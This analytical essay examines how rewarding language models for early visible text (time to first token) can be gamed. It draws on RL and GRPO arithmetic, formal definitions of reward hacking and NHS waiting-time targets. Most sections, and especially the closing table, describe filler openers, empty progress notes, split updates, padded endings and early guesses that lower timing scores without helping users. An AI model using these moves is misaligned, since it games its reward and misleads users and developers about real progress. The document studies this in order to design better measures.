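# Filler in place of substance: how rewarding language models for early output can be gamed

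## Why waiting time is measured and how it enters training

Many current large language models write out their reasoning before they answer, usually where the user cannot see it. This tends to improve the answer, but it makes the user wait. Developers therefore measure the wait, and some train models to shorten it. If the measurement stops when any visible text appears, a model can shorten the measured wait by opening with filler, which is text that tells the user nothing about the task, such as "Good question, let me look into that." Several research groups name this risk and design around it, but few have measured it.

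### From tokens to silence

A model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, one at a time. For a prompt $x$, the probability of a response $y$ that is $T$ tokens long is

$$p(y_{1:T} \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and every token before it. So a response with more tokens takes longer to generate, and each token becomes part of the input for later ones. *When to Think, When to Speak* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes text the user can see as a public commitment that the rest of the response has to stay consistent with. A model that states an answer before its reasoning supports one may be unable to revise it.

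Hidden reasoning is text the model writes for itself before or between visible passages. The model generates it in the same way and at the same speed as the answer, and markers in the output separate the two. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, describes blocks of reasoning that arrive before the answer. On Anthropic's newest models, these blocks are empty unless the developer asks for a summary, so by default users see nothing while the model reasons.

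The silence before a visible answer can last seconds or minutes. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Wait to Reply*, ran two models through simulated medical consultations and found that both did best with about 400 tokens of reasoning per turn, which takes roughly four seconds at the 100 tokens a second they assume. They note that the gap between speakers in human conversation is commonly around 200 milliseconds and seldom exceeds four seconds. On competition mathematics, one conventionally trained model that Wei and colleagues tested wrote an average of about 21,300 tokens before its visible answer, which would take about three and a half minutes at the same speed.

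### Seconds and tokens

The standard measure is time to first token, or TTFT. Anthropic's *Reducing latency* defines it as the time from sending the prompt to the first token of the response. This definition is ambiguous when a model's reasoning is hidden, because the user may never see the first token. For a reasoning model, the useful measure is the wait until the first visible text, and Anthropic's newer documentation uses the phrase "time-to-first-text-token".

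Engineers who run models on servers treat time to first token (TTFT) as a property of the serving system. In SemiAnalysis' glossary entry *Latency*, TTFT covers the time a request spends in a queue plus the time the server needs to process the prompt, while time per output token measures the pace afterwards. Epoch AI, a research group, used TTFT in this sense to compare how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models slow down as prompts grow. This measure depends on hardware, load and prompt length, so a company can improve it by buying faster chips, without changing the output.

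A behavioural measure counts tokens and depends on what the model writes. *Mind-Paced Speaking* (2025), a paper on speech models, counts the extra tokens generated between the end of the user's question and the first token of the response. *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the name time to first token (TTFT) but redefines it as the relative position of the first answer token in the complete response. Wang and colleagues convert token counts to time by dividing the number of generated tokens by a fixed speed, because measured times vary with hardware and software and are hard to reproduce.

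Training can change only what a model writes, not how long a request waits in a queue. If developers train a model on a score measured in seconds, the model can improve that score only by changing what it writes, so in training, measuring seconds is an indirect way of counting tokens.

For voice systems, the counterpart of TTFT is time to first response, the wait from the end of the user's speech to the first audible reply. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports a cut of about 67% in this wait from a design in which a fast process starts talking while a slower one is still reasoning. This measures only how soon the user hears something, and the answer may come much later.

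Some models alternate between hidden reasoning and visible partial answers, a pattern known as interleaved reasoning. For these there is also the inter-update wait, the gap between one piece of visible text and the next. Wei and colleagues measure it as the average length, in tokens, of the hidden stretches between visible passages. (For models that reason once and then answer, the value they report equals the opening silence.)

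In an invented example that compares the measures, a user asks a model, "Plan A costs £12 a month plus a £60 joining fee. Plan B costs £15 a month. Which is cheaper over two years?" The server takes half a second to start, and the model then writes 100 tokens a second.

| Seconds since request | Tokens written | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0 | The question arrives |
| 0.5 | 0 | Hidden reasoning about plan A begins |
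| 3.5 | 300 | Visible text: "Plan A comes to £348." |
| 3.7 | 320 | Hidden reasoning about plan B begins |
| 5.7 | 520 | Visible text: "Plan B comes to £360, so plan A is cheaper by £12." |
| 6.0 | 550 | The response ends |

The time to first token (TTFT) here is 3.5 seconds, or 300 tokens, or 55% of the way through the response. The wait between updates is two seconds, or 200 tokens. Faster chips would reduce the times in seconds but not the token counts.

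### How training changes what a model writes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example outputs. A trainer would pair the phone-plan question with a written response, perhaps the one in the table, and adjust the model so that each token of the response becomes more probable given the tokens before it. This process does not score the response. The model learns whatever patterns the examples share, including where visible text begins.

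Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example responses. The model writes its own responses to the question, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score might be 1 if the response names plan A as cheaper and 0 otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, identifies the main problem as one final reward supervising many tokens. If a correct response happens to open with a pleasantry, the pleasantry gets credit too. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on models that read images, raises the same concern about generic templates and formatting phrases. Its method shifts credit towards the tokens that depend most on the image and the question.

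Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is an RL method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. The model writes a group of responses, and each one gets an "advantage",

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for response $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely. If two of four answers to the phone-plan question are right, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four are right there is nothing to learn, and Wei and colleagues discard such groups. But suppose the trainer adds a bonus of 0.1 for showing text early, and one of the four correct responses earns it. The advantages are now about +1.73 for that response and −0.58 for the rest. A bonus of 0.01 would give practically the same numbers, because dividing by the spread cancels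 the size of the bonus. Once a model reliably gets a prompt right, even a tiny timing term can steer the whole update on that prompt.

A KL penalty charges the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy from before RL began. Xie and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

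Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as their output probabilities move apart, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that divergence is penalized. Suppose the reference model opens with visible text on one phone-plan response in a hundred, and the trained model on ninety-nine in a hundred. This change alone gives a divergence of about 4.5. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the penalty is 0.045, which is less than the 0.1 bonus for opening with visible text.

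### How timing gets into training

The most direct way to bring waiting time into training is to make it part of the reward. *Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes a speech model whose reward has six terms, one of which penalises reasoning left over after the user has stopped talking. The other terms are there partly because optimising latency alone can produce "premature answers, empty thoughts, or malformed action traces". *Thinking-while-speaking* (2026) uses a reward to control how long a speech model reasons between spoken passages. In *Timely Machine* (2026), the reward depends on real elapsed time, including both the model's generation and its tool use. Time is counted until the task is complete, so an early remark does not shorten it.

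Developers can also require a format that calls for early answers. Xie and colleagues instruct their model to share partial answers "as soon as you become confident about the intermediate results". The basic version of their method rewards the format and a correct final answer but not a shorter wait, yet they report that interleaving these partial answers with reasoning cut TTFT by over 80% on average. The models learned the format quickly, well before their accuracy stopped improving, so a model can evidently learn to give early answers much faster than it learns to give better ones.

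Training on examples can change the wait between updates without any reward. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on interleaved examples built from about 330,000 prompts with reasoning and answers. On competition mathematics, their smaller model's wait between updates was 4,035 tokens after this fine-tuning, compared with 20,542 for the same model trained on conventional examples. Its accuracy was also lower, at 38.3% compared with 62.9%, and recovered only after a later round of RL.

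Timing can enter, finally, through the choice of which version to ship. Training leaves behind a series of saved models, or checkpoints, and those of Wei and colleagues' larger model differ widely on the same mathematics test:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Inter-update wait (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional reasoning, end of RL | 80.6% | 16,709 |
| Interleaved, after SFT | 50.8% | 3,522 |
| Interleaved, partway through RL | 76.0% | 8,619 |
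| Interleaved, end of RL | 79.2% | 13,829 |

RL in these runs rewarded only correct answers, and the silences grew longer as accuracy recovered. This gives developers a reason to want a timing reward. They could instead ship the halfway checkpoint, giving up about three points of accuracy for 38% shorter waits. But a team that saves many checkpoints and picks the one with the best timing score has optimised for that score, even if timing was never part of the reward.

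### Progress updates in deployed products

Users wait longest without output when they use agents, systems that call tools such as a file search or a test runner many times before they finish. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) that it trained the model to keep users informed of plans, decisions and context as it works, in messages called user updates or preambles. It does not say how it scored these messages. The guide's sample instructions require an update at least every six steps or eight tool calls, and each update must state at least one concrete outcome since the last. The guide also advises against too many phrases like "got it".

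The same guide has a sample instruction for posting a message before any reasoning begins, which it says improves perceived latency. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* presents the technique as a way to improve "time to first visible token" and has the model acknowledge the request and state its first step in one or two sentences. A message written at that point can hardly report a finding, but it may still be useful. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed OpenAI's Codex coding app doing this and wrote that long tasks felt less as though the model had crashed. OpenAI also tells developers to compare models on end-to-end latency, which an opening message does not shorten.

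Updates can also interfere with the work. OpenAI told developers using its GPT-5.3-Codex model to remove any prompting for plans, preambles or status updates, because such prompting could make the model stop before the job was done. OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, includes a sample prompt stating that the model's updates collapse once the final answer appears, so the answer has to make sense without them.

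Anthropic's recent advice mostly concerns models that write too little. Its *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that the model writes fewer updates than its predecessor during long runs of tool calls, and that users see it "go quiet for minutes at a time". Its *Prompting best practices* adds that the newer Fable 5.2 may make its first tool call without saying what it is about to do, and recommends asking for an opening line and regular updates. Anthropic's sample update reports that a retry routine never refreshes an expired login token, then names the file the model will edit to fix it. Anthropic says a pause of several seconds before such an update is normal.

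If only timing counted, that update would score lower than "Sure, looking into it now", which needs no investigation and can appear at once. Wei and colleagues warn that optimising only for when the first visible output appears can reward filler. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it.

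## How optimising a proxy goes wrong in general

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who stated it in 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Britain's monetary authorities had changed their approach in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his paper, calls the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". He concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. In a later recollection, which a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line". He writes that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 might have upset any economic forecast, but that the relationships policymakers had chosen as targets broke down worst.

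The better-known wording of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo note in *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, that she was discussing examination performance.

Both versions come from the study of people, who can anticipate a target. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, Bevan and Hood (2006) say the law holds because people change their conduct once they know that someone will use their data to control them. With a language model, the score can stop tracking the goal even if the model has no notion of a target, because RL makes high-scoring responses more likely whatever the reason for the high score.

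### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so that selecting for a high score also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. In timing, a team might save fifty checkpoints and ship the one with the shortest measured wait, though part of its lead came from chance in the test. If the score is the true quality $G$ plus independent noise $N$, both normally distributed around zero, the expected quality behind a score of $p$ is

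$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid G+N=p] = p\,\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_N^2}$$

where $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_N^2$ are the two variances. When these are equal, a checkpoint that scores ten points above average is on average five points better. A higher score is still good news here, just less good than it looks. *Embedded Agency* suggests that this is the easiest variant to beat, because a developer who knows how noisy the score is can discount it.

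In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the proxy tracked the goal. Cutting a silence from twenty seconds to five may help the user, but cutting it to nothing leaves no time for hidden reasoning to inform the first visible words. Premature commitment often fits this description. *Embedded Agency* considers the extremal variant harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

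Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy correlates with a goal but does not cause it. As *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises it, intervening on one may then fail to affect the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model (a model trained to score responses) may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and training against its scores will then produce longer answers that are no better. Rewarding early text can fail in the same way, because easy questions lead to both early text and early help, while a greeting provides only early text.

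In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the proxy. For example, a company might have its model greet every user because a public speed ranking measures the time to the first visible token. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the term for a model that actively manipulates its own proxy. According to the paper, the models in its 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, but later systems might. A model that wrote filler only when it recognised a timed test would be manipulating its proxy in this way.

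Filler is mainly a causal failure. Suppose 45 of 100 requests are easy, and before training a model shows text within five seconds on only those 45, each time with a useful partial answer. Early text is then a perfect sign of early help. After training on a timing score, the model shows text within five seconds on all 100 requests, using filler for the other 55. Early text is now more than twice as common, but nobody gets help sooner. Extremal failure can add to this, because when the reward favours waits too short for the model to find anything, filler and guesses are the main ways left to score well. Calling filler an adversarial failure would require evidence of manipulation, because ordinary RL can produce filler without manipulation.

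### When a proxy is hackable

Goodhart's law describes a tendency. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replaced it with a definition that a mathematician can check. They compare policies, where a policy is a complete rule for how a system behaves (for a language model, the probability it gives to every possible next token). Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under one reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ the average under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

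$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, moving from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. One such pair is enough.

Three hypothetical policies for answering the phone-plan question illustrate how this applies to timing. All three end with the same correct answer, and the pleasantry has no value to this user.

| Policy | Tokens before first visible text | Tokens before first useful text |
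|---|---|---|
| Interleaved: works out plan A, shows its cost, then works out plan B | 300 | 300 |
| Silent: works out both plans, then answers | 500 | 500 |
| Greeting: writes a 10-token pleasantry, then does the same as Silent | 0 | 510 |

If the proxy rewards a short wait for visible text, the order from best to worst is Greeting, Interleaved, Silent. If the true reward is higher the sooner useful text appears, the order is Interleaved, Silent, Greeting. The timing score is hackable because Greeting moves from first place to last. Without Greeting, the two orders agree and the score is safe. Whether a timing score can go wrong therefore depends on both its formula and which behaviours training can reach.

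In the table, Greeting delays useful text by only 10 tokens compared with Silent, but by 210 compared with Interleaved. The pleasantry itself therefore does little harm. Most of the harm comes from rewarding it above the partial answer that the model could have given. Skalse and colleagues suggest a looser definition that ignores pairs whose true rewards differ by less than some chosen amount. With a threshold of 50 tokens, of these two swaps, only the one between Interleaved and Greeting would still count.

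Leaving things out of a reward is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much to the owner.

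Allowing the robot to choose at random removes most of this safety. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. This is worth 1.5 on average, while cleaning only the attic is worth 1. But the two-room proxy gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 1, so the proxy that was safe for fixed choices is now hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, across all policies that may act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

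A policy can mix the best behaviour with the worst by choosing between them at random. Suppose some other policy is as good as a 70% chance of the best behaviour on the true reward, but only as good as a 50% chance on the proxy. A mix with a 60% chance of the best behaviour then beats that policy on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. To prevent this, the two percentages must match for every policy, which means both rewards rank policies the same way. The full proof, for policies that cannot settle on one behaviour at the start and stick to it, takes more work. Language models choose their tokens by probability, so they can mix behaviours in this way. A timing score that agrees with the user's interests only most of the time is therefore hackable in principle.

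That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because hackability is, as Skalse and colleagues write, "far from a guarantee of hacking". They call their definition arguably too strict, since it counts behaviours with a low proxy reward and a high true reward that training is unlikely to find, such as an agent solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They cite a 2022 experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Typically, they write, both rewards rise at first, and then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. If timing scores behave like this, a team that checks its model early in training may see real improvement and conclude that the score is sound.

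A later definition asks only whether optimisation leaves users worse off than before. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a reference policy, the same kind of baseline that a KL penalty uses, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it, $\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}$, earns less true reward than the reference:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

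In the paper's traffic control example, the true reward is less total commuting time, and typical human driving sets the threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that its corrected reward functions meet the standard, because maximising them never does worse than the reference policy.

Whether filler counts as hacking by this definition depends heavily on the choice of reference. If the model was already giving partial answers before training, replacing them with greetings is hacking. But if it used to stay silent for 500 tokens and now writes a 10-token greeting followed by a partial answer at token 310, the user is better off than before. This change wouldn't count as hacking, although the greeting still earns a reward and delays the answer.

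### Paying for one task out of two

Economists have studied the same difficulty as a problem of pay. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 model concerns jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Teaching is one example, since exam results leave out much of what schools are meant to do. According to Bevan and Hood's summary of the result, gaming will significantly distort performance whether there are a few good indicators or a larger number of poor ones.

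A simplified version with two tasks shows the mechanism. A worker puts effort $e_1$ into a task that the employer can measure and $e_2$ into one that the employer cannot. The bonus is $w$ for each unit of measured effort. The worker also takes some satisfaction in both tasks, worth 1 per unit, and finds effort on each more tiring the more the other demands. The worker therefore chooses $e_1$ and $e_2$ to maximise

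$$(1+w)\,e_1 + e_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e_1^2 + e_2^2\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,e_1 e_2$$

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

$$e_1 = \frac{2+4w}{3}, \qquad e_2 = \frac{2-2w}{3}$$

With no bonus, each task gets 2/3 of a unit of effort. A bonus of 1/2 doubles effort on the measured task to 4/3 and halves effort on the unmeasured task to 1/3. At a bonus of 1, the measured task gets 2 units and the unmeasured task gets none, so an employer who looks only at the measured task sees three times as much output as with no bonus.

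This depends on the last term of the formula, which makes the two tasks compete. If effort on one made the other easier, the bonus would increase effort on both. For language models, the tasks compete at the start of a response, because every token of hidden reasoning that might produce a useful finding also delays the first visible text. They compete less if the score counts only useful text, since the model then has to reach a finding before it earns the reward.

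The employer in this example could protect the unmeasured task by paying a smaller bonus. Under GRPO, a smaller timing bonus may not help, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which can cancel the reduction.

### Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

The health service in England has had a target that, like TTFT, measured only the time to an early point of contact. In December 1993 a health minister told Parliament that the figures hospitals had to supply for new league tables included the percentage of emergency patients "seen and assessed for treatment within five minutes" of arriving (Hansard, 1993). In July 1996 an MP named Redmond asked the government to ensure that hospitals did not hire nurses "solely to greet patients within five minutes of arrival".

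A nurse employed to greet patients would be the nearest human equivalent of filler, since the greeting would stop the clock without bringing treatment closer. The minister's reply in Hansard (1996) does not settle whether any hospital did this. He said that staff had assessed 94% of patients within five minutes between January and April, that the standard had improved practice, and that the government was revising it because many clinicians wanted it to fit clinical work more closely. On paper, the standard was also stricter than TTFT because it required an assessment as well as contact.

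The evidence is much better for the targets of the early 2000s. From 2001 the Department of Health published a star rating for each English health care organisation, based on about 50 kinds of target, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours, and ambulance services had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes.

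The National Audit Office's *Improving Emergency Care in England* (2004) found that the reported share of patients spending over four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, even though more people were using the departments. It also found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied. In 1999–2000, some ambulance services reached only 40% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. After the eight-minute target became central to their ratings in 2002–03, the worst-performing service reached nearly 70%.

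Some of the improvement existed only in the figures. Officially, 96% of emergency patients were dealt with within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients surveyed reported this. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In some services the number of recorded responses jumped at exactly eight minutes, where it should have declined smoothly. The services also differed on when the clock started and on what counted as life-threatening, a category that covered fewer than 10% of emergency calls in some places and more than 50% in others.

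Hospitals found ways to meet the four-hour target without treating people sooner. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry. This starts the clock late, while filler stops it early. Both work because the measured time differs from the time the patient or user actually waits. Doctors' surveys reported that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for an emergency admission, and some met it by moving trolleys into hallways and calling them beds.

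The worst documented harm was to patients whose care no target covered. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards it. A parliamentary committee reported that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and that this was probably an underestimate. In the multitask model's terms, new appointments were the measured task and follow-ups were the unmeasured one.

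Even so, there is evidence that the targets reduced waiting. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no such ratings, and in March 2003 between 10% and 22% of the people on their hospital waiting lists had waited over a year for admission, compared with almost none in England. The writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted in a London School of Economics (LSE) account of Bevan's research, has no doubt that the approach worked by making managers concentrate on waiting times, which fell "sharply and steadily". Bevan and Hood are more cautious. They could not say how much of the improvement was genuine, because between 7% and 33% of organisations in the studies they cite gamed their figures, and nobody had audited the data systematically.

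To address that gap, they propose independent audits of the data, in-person inspections, and some uncertainty about exactly what the inspectors will measure. Speed cameras already rely on such uncertainty, since drivers may know where a camera is but not whether it is on or what speed will trigger it. A developer could do something similar by reading a random sample of responses and checking the model against a timing measure not used in its training.

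## How filler lowers a timing score, and measures that resist it

A developer who wants quicker answers could train a model on a reward with one part for being right and one for showing text early:

$$R = C - \lambda p$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, $p$ is the position of the first visible token in the response, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each token of delay, which sets the weight of speed relative to accuracy. Filler lets a model keep $p$ low without giving up accuracy, because the model can open with a few empty words and still do all of its reasoning afterwards.

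### Why a smaller penalty does not remove filler

Suppose a model answers the phone-plan question by reasoning silently for 500 tokens and then naming the right plan. Its first visible token is at position 501, so its reward is $1 - 501\lambda$. If it opens with "Let me work through this" and then does exactly the same reasoning, its first visible token is at position 1 and its reward is $1 - \lambda$. The opener therefore gains

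$$(1 - \lambda) - (1 - 501\lambda) = 500\lambda$$

which is positive at every positive $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, the opener is worth half a point. With $\lambda$ at one millionth, it is worth 0.0005, which is still more than silence earns. The incentive disappears only when $\lambda$ is zero, and then timing no longer counts at all.

This assumes that the opener does not affect accuracy. If it lowered the probability of a correct answer by $\delta$, it would raise the expected reward only when $500\lambda$ exceeded $\delta$. A KL penalty could also outweigh a small enough gain. But $\delta$ is probably small, because the opener adds only five words before 500 tokens of reasoning.

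Unlike filler, an early guess puts the correctness reward at risk. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time if it answers at once and 95% of the time after 500 tokens of reasoning. The guess scores $0.60 - \lambda$ on average and the silent response scores $0.95 - 501\lambda$, so guessing scores higher only when $\lambda$ is above 0.0007. A developer can remove the incentive to guess by keeping $\lambda$ below that value.

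Filler followed by full reasoning earns $0.95 - \lambda$, which is more than the guess earns, whatever $\lambda$ is. A model that has learned to write filler therefore gains nothing by guessing. A developer who sees no premature answers during training might mistakenly attribute their absence to a well-chosen $\lambda$.

### When every answer is correct

GRPO makes the size of $\lambda$ matter even less. If every response in a group is correct, the mean reward is $1 - \lambda\bar{p}$, where $\bar{p}$ is the mean position of the first visible token. The standard deviation of the rewards is $\lambda s_p$, where $s_p$ is the standard deviation of those positions. The advantage of response $i$ is then

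$$A_i = \frac{(1 - \lambda p_i) - (1 - \lambda \bar{p})}{\lambda s_p} = \frac{\bar{p} - p_i}{s_p}$$

Both $\lambda$ and correctness have dropped out, leaving only timing. The same happens when every response is wrong, because replacing the two 1s with 0s doesn't change the result.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this cancellation for small extra rewards in general. Its method treats the majority answer as correct, so the result covers any group whose members all agree. The paper notes that the shared answer may be wrong. In practice the cancellation is only approximate, because the training code adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It no longer holds once $\lambda s_p$ is about as small as that constant.

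The next table works out the advantages for four correct responses to the phone-plan question.

| Response | First visible token | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Filler, then full reasoning | 1 | +1.59 |
| Useful partial answer, then more reasoning | 301 | +0.12 |
| Silence, then the answer | 501 | −0.86 |
| Silence, then the answer | 501 | −0.86 |

The partial answer is the only response that helps the user early, but it gets almost no credit. If one of the silent responses also switches to filler, the partial answer's advantage falls to −0.47, and training with a reward meant to encourage early help then makes partial answers less likely.

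The value of $\lambda$ matters again when a group contains both right and wrong answers. Suppose a group has two right and two wrong responses, and in each pair one response opens with filler while the other is silent for 500 tokens. With $\lambda$ at 0.0001, filler raises a response's advantage by about 0.1, while being right raises it by about 2. If all four responses were right, filler would raise the advantage by 2.

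When nearly all responses in a group are correct, a timing penalty can discourage some of the correct ones. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the same problem for length penalties, noting that when 15 of 16 responses are correct, some correct ones may get negative advantages just for being longer than average. For timing, suppose 15 of 16 responses are correct, five of the correct ones open with filler, and the other 11 responses are silent for 500 tokens. A correct silent response is 0.0625 above the group's average for correctness and starts about 156 tokens later than average. Its advantage is negative whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.0004, so training discourages a correct answer because it didn't open with filler.

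Dr. GRPO, a variant of the method, does not divide by the spread, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. The advantage in an all-correct group becomes $\lambda(\bar{p} - p_i)$, so with $\lambda$ at 0.0001 the filler response in the table gets +0.03 instead of +1.59. It still ranks first, but it no longer dominates the update. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when rewards were noisy and closely bunched, because the division magnifies tiny differences. Removing it made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

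Discarding all-correct groups, as Wei and colleagues do, also prevents responses from being compared on timing alone, provided the filter checks correctness. A filter that only checks whether rewards differ would keep these groups, because the timing term makes their rewards differ.

These calculations show which behavior training favors, but not how much a real model would adopt it. RL can reinforce filler only if the model sometimes writes it.

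### Measures based on token position

For models that alternate between hidden reasoning and visible text, Wei and colleagues define three measures, all counted in tokens:

- **Average response index** is the mean position of all visible tokens.
- **Average block onset** is the mean position of the first token in each visible passage.
- **Average inter-response wait** is their name for the inter-update wait. The calculations below count the opening silence as one of the waits.

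Suppose a model writes 20,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and then a 500-token answer. In a second version, it also shows a three-token note, "Still checking.", nine times during the reasoning, at intervals of 2,000 tokens. The reasoning and the answer stay the same.

| Measure | Without notes | With nine notes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average inter-response wait | 20,000 | 2,000 | −90% |
| Average block onset | 20,001 | 11,015 | −45% |
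| Average response index | 20,251 | 19,752 | −2% |
| Position where the answer starts | 20,001 | 20,028 | +0.1% |

At 100 tokens a second, the user waits 200 seconds for the answer in the first version and about 200.25 seconds in the second.

The measures disagree because they count different things. Average block onset counts every passage once, so a three-token note weighs as much as the 500-token answer. The average response index counts every visible token once, and the notes supply only 27 of 527. (Lag measures in live translation also average over words.)

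The average response index therefore resists short filler but rewards long filler. If the model opens with 500 tokens of pleasantries and then reasons without visible output, the index falls from 20,251 to 10,501, even though the answer arrives five seconds later.

A model can also lower the average inter-response wait without showing anything earlier. Suppose it stays silent for 20,000 tokens and then splits its answer into ten pieces, with one hidden token between consecutive pieces. The ten waits, one of 20,000 tokens and nine of a single token, average 2,001 tokens. This almost matches the score with nine notes, but the user still sees nothing for 200 seconds.

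Using the longest wait instead of the average would expose this trick, because splitting the answer leaves the longest wait at 20,000 tokens. Wei and colleagues tried this measure in a side experiment, rewarding correct responses whose longest hidden stretch was short. But the nine empty notes still cut the longest wait to 2,000 tokens, so this measure is also open to filler.

A large fall in waits alongside a small fall in the average response index can come from either filler or short, useful updates, and telling them apart requires reading the updates. Wei and colleagues' smaller model shows this pattern on competition mathematics, with waits 60% shorter than a conventionally trained model's and an average response index 17% lower. Its updates may be useful, since it was trained on examples whose early text followed from the reasoning.

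Xie and colleagues express time to first token (TTFT) as a share of the response, so a longer ending also lowers the score, even if the first visible token comes no sooner. In the phone-plan example, another 450 tokens of closing remarks would reduce the share from 55% to 30%.

Xie and colleagues' results show how this can mislead, although nothing suggests that their models padded responses on purpose. When they added a reward for correct intermediate answers, their smaller model's average TTFT fell slightly, from 0.172 to 0.169 of the response, but the reported average response length grew from 253 to 369 tokens. Multiplying these averages puts the first answer token at about position 43 without the extra reward and 62 with it, so users would have waited longer. This is a rough estimate because they do not say which model size the lengths come from, but using the larger model's TTFT values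 leads to the same conclusion.

Any model that shows text from the start gets a TTFT of zero, the best possible score on this measure. Xie and colleagues give this score to an untrained model that answers directly and to one that writes its reasoning where the user can see it. The smaller versions of these models answered 12% and 17% of questions correctly, compared with 42% for the version trained to interleave. Ranking the models by timing alone would put the two weakest first.

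### Ways to lower the score

The next table sets out the main ways to improve a timing score without helping the user sooner.

| Move | Example | Scores it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "Good question, let me look into that." | TTFT, average block onset |
| Restating the question | "You want the cheaper plan over two years." | TTFT, average block onset |
| Empty progress notes | "Still checking." | Inter-update wait, longest wait, average block onset |
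| Splitting one update | "Plan A comes to", then "£348." | Inter-update wait |
| Padding the ending | A closing summary that nobody asked for | TTFT as a share of the response |
| Guessing early | "Plan B, since it has no joining fee." | TTFT, average block onset, most measures of content |

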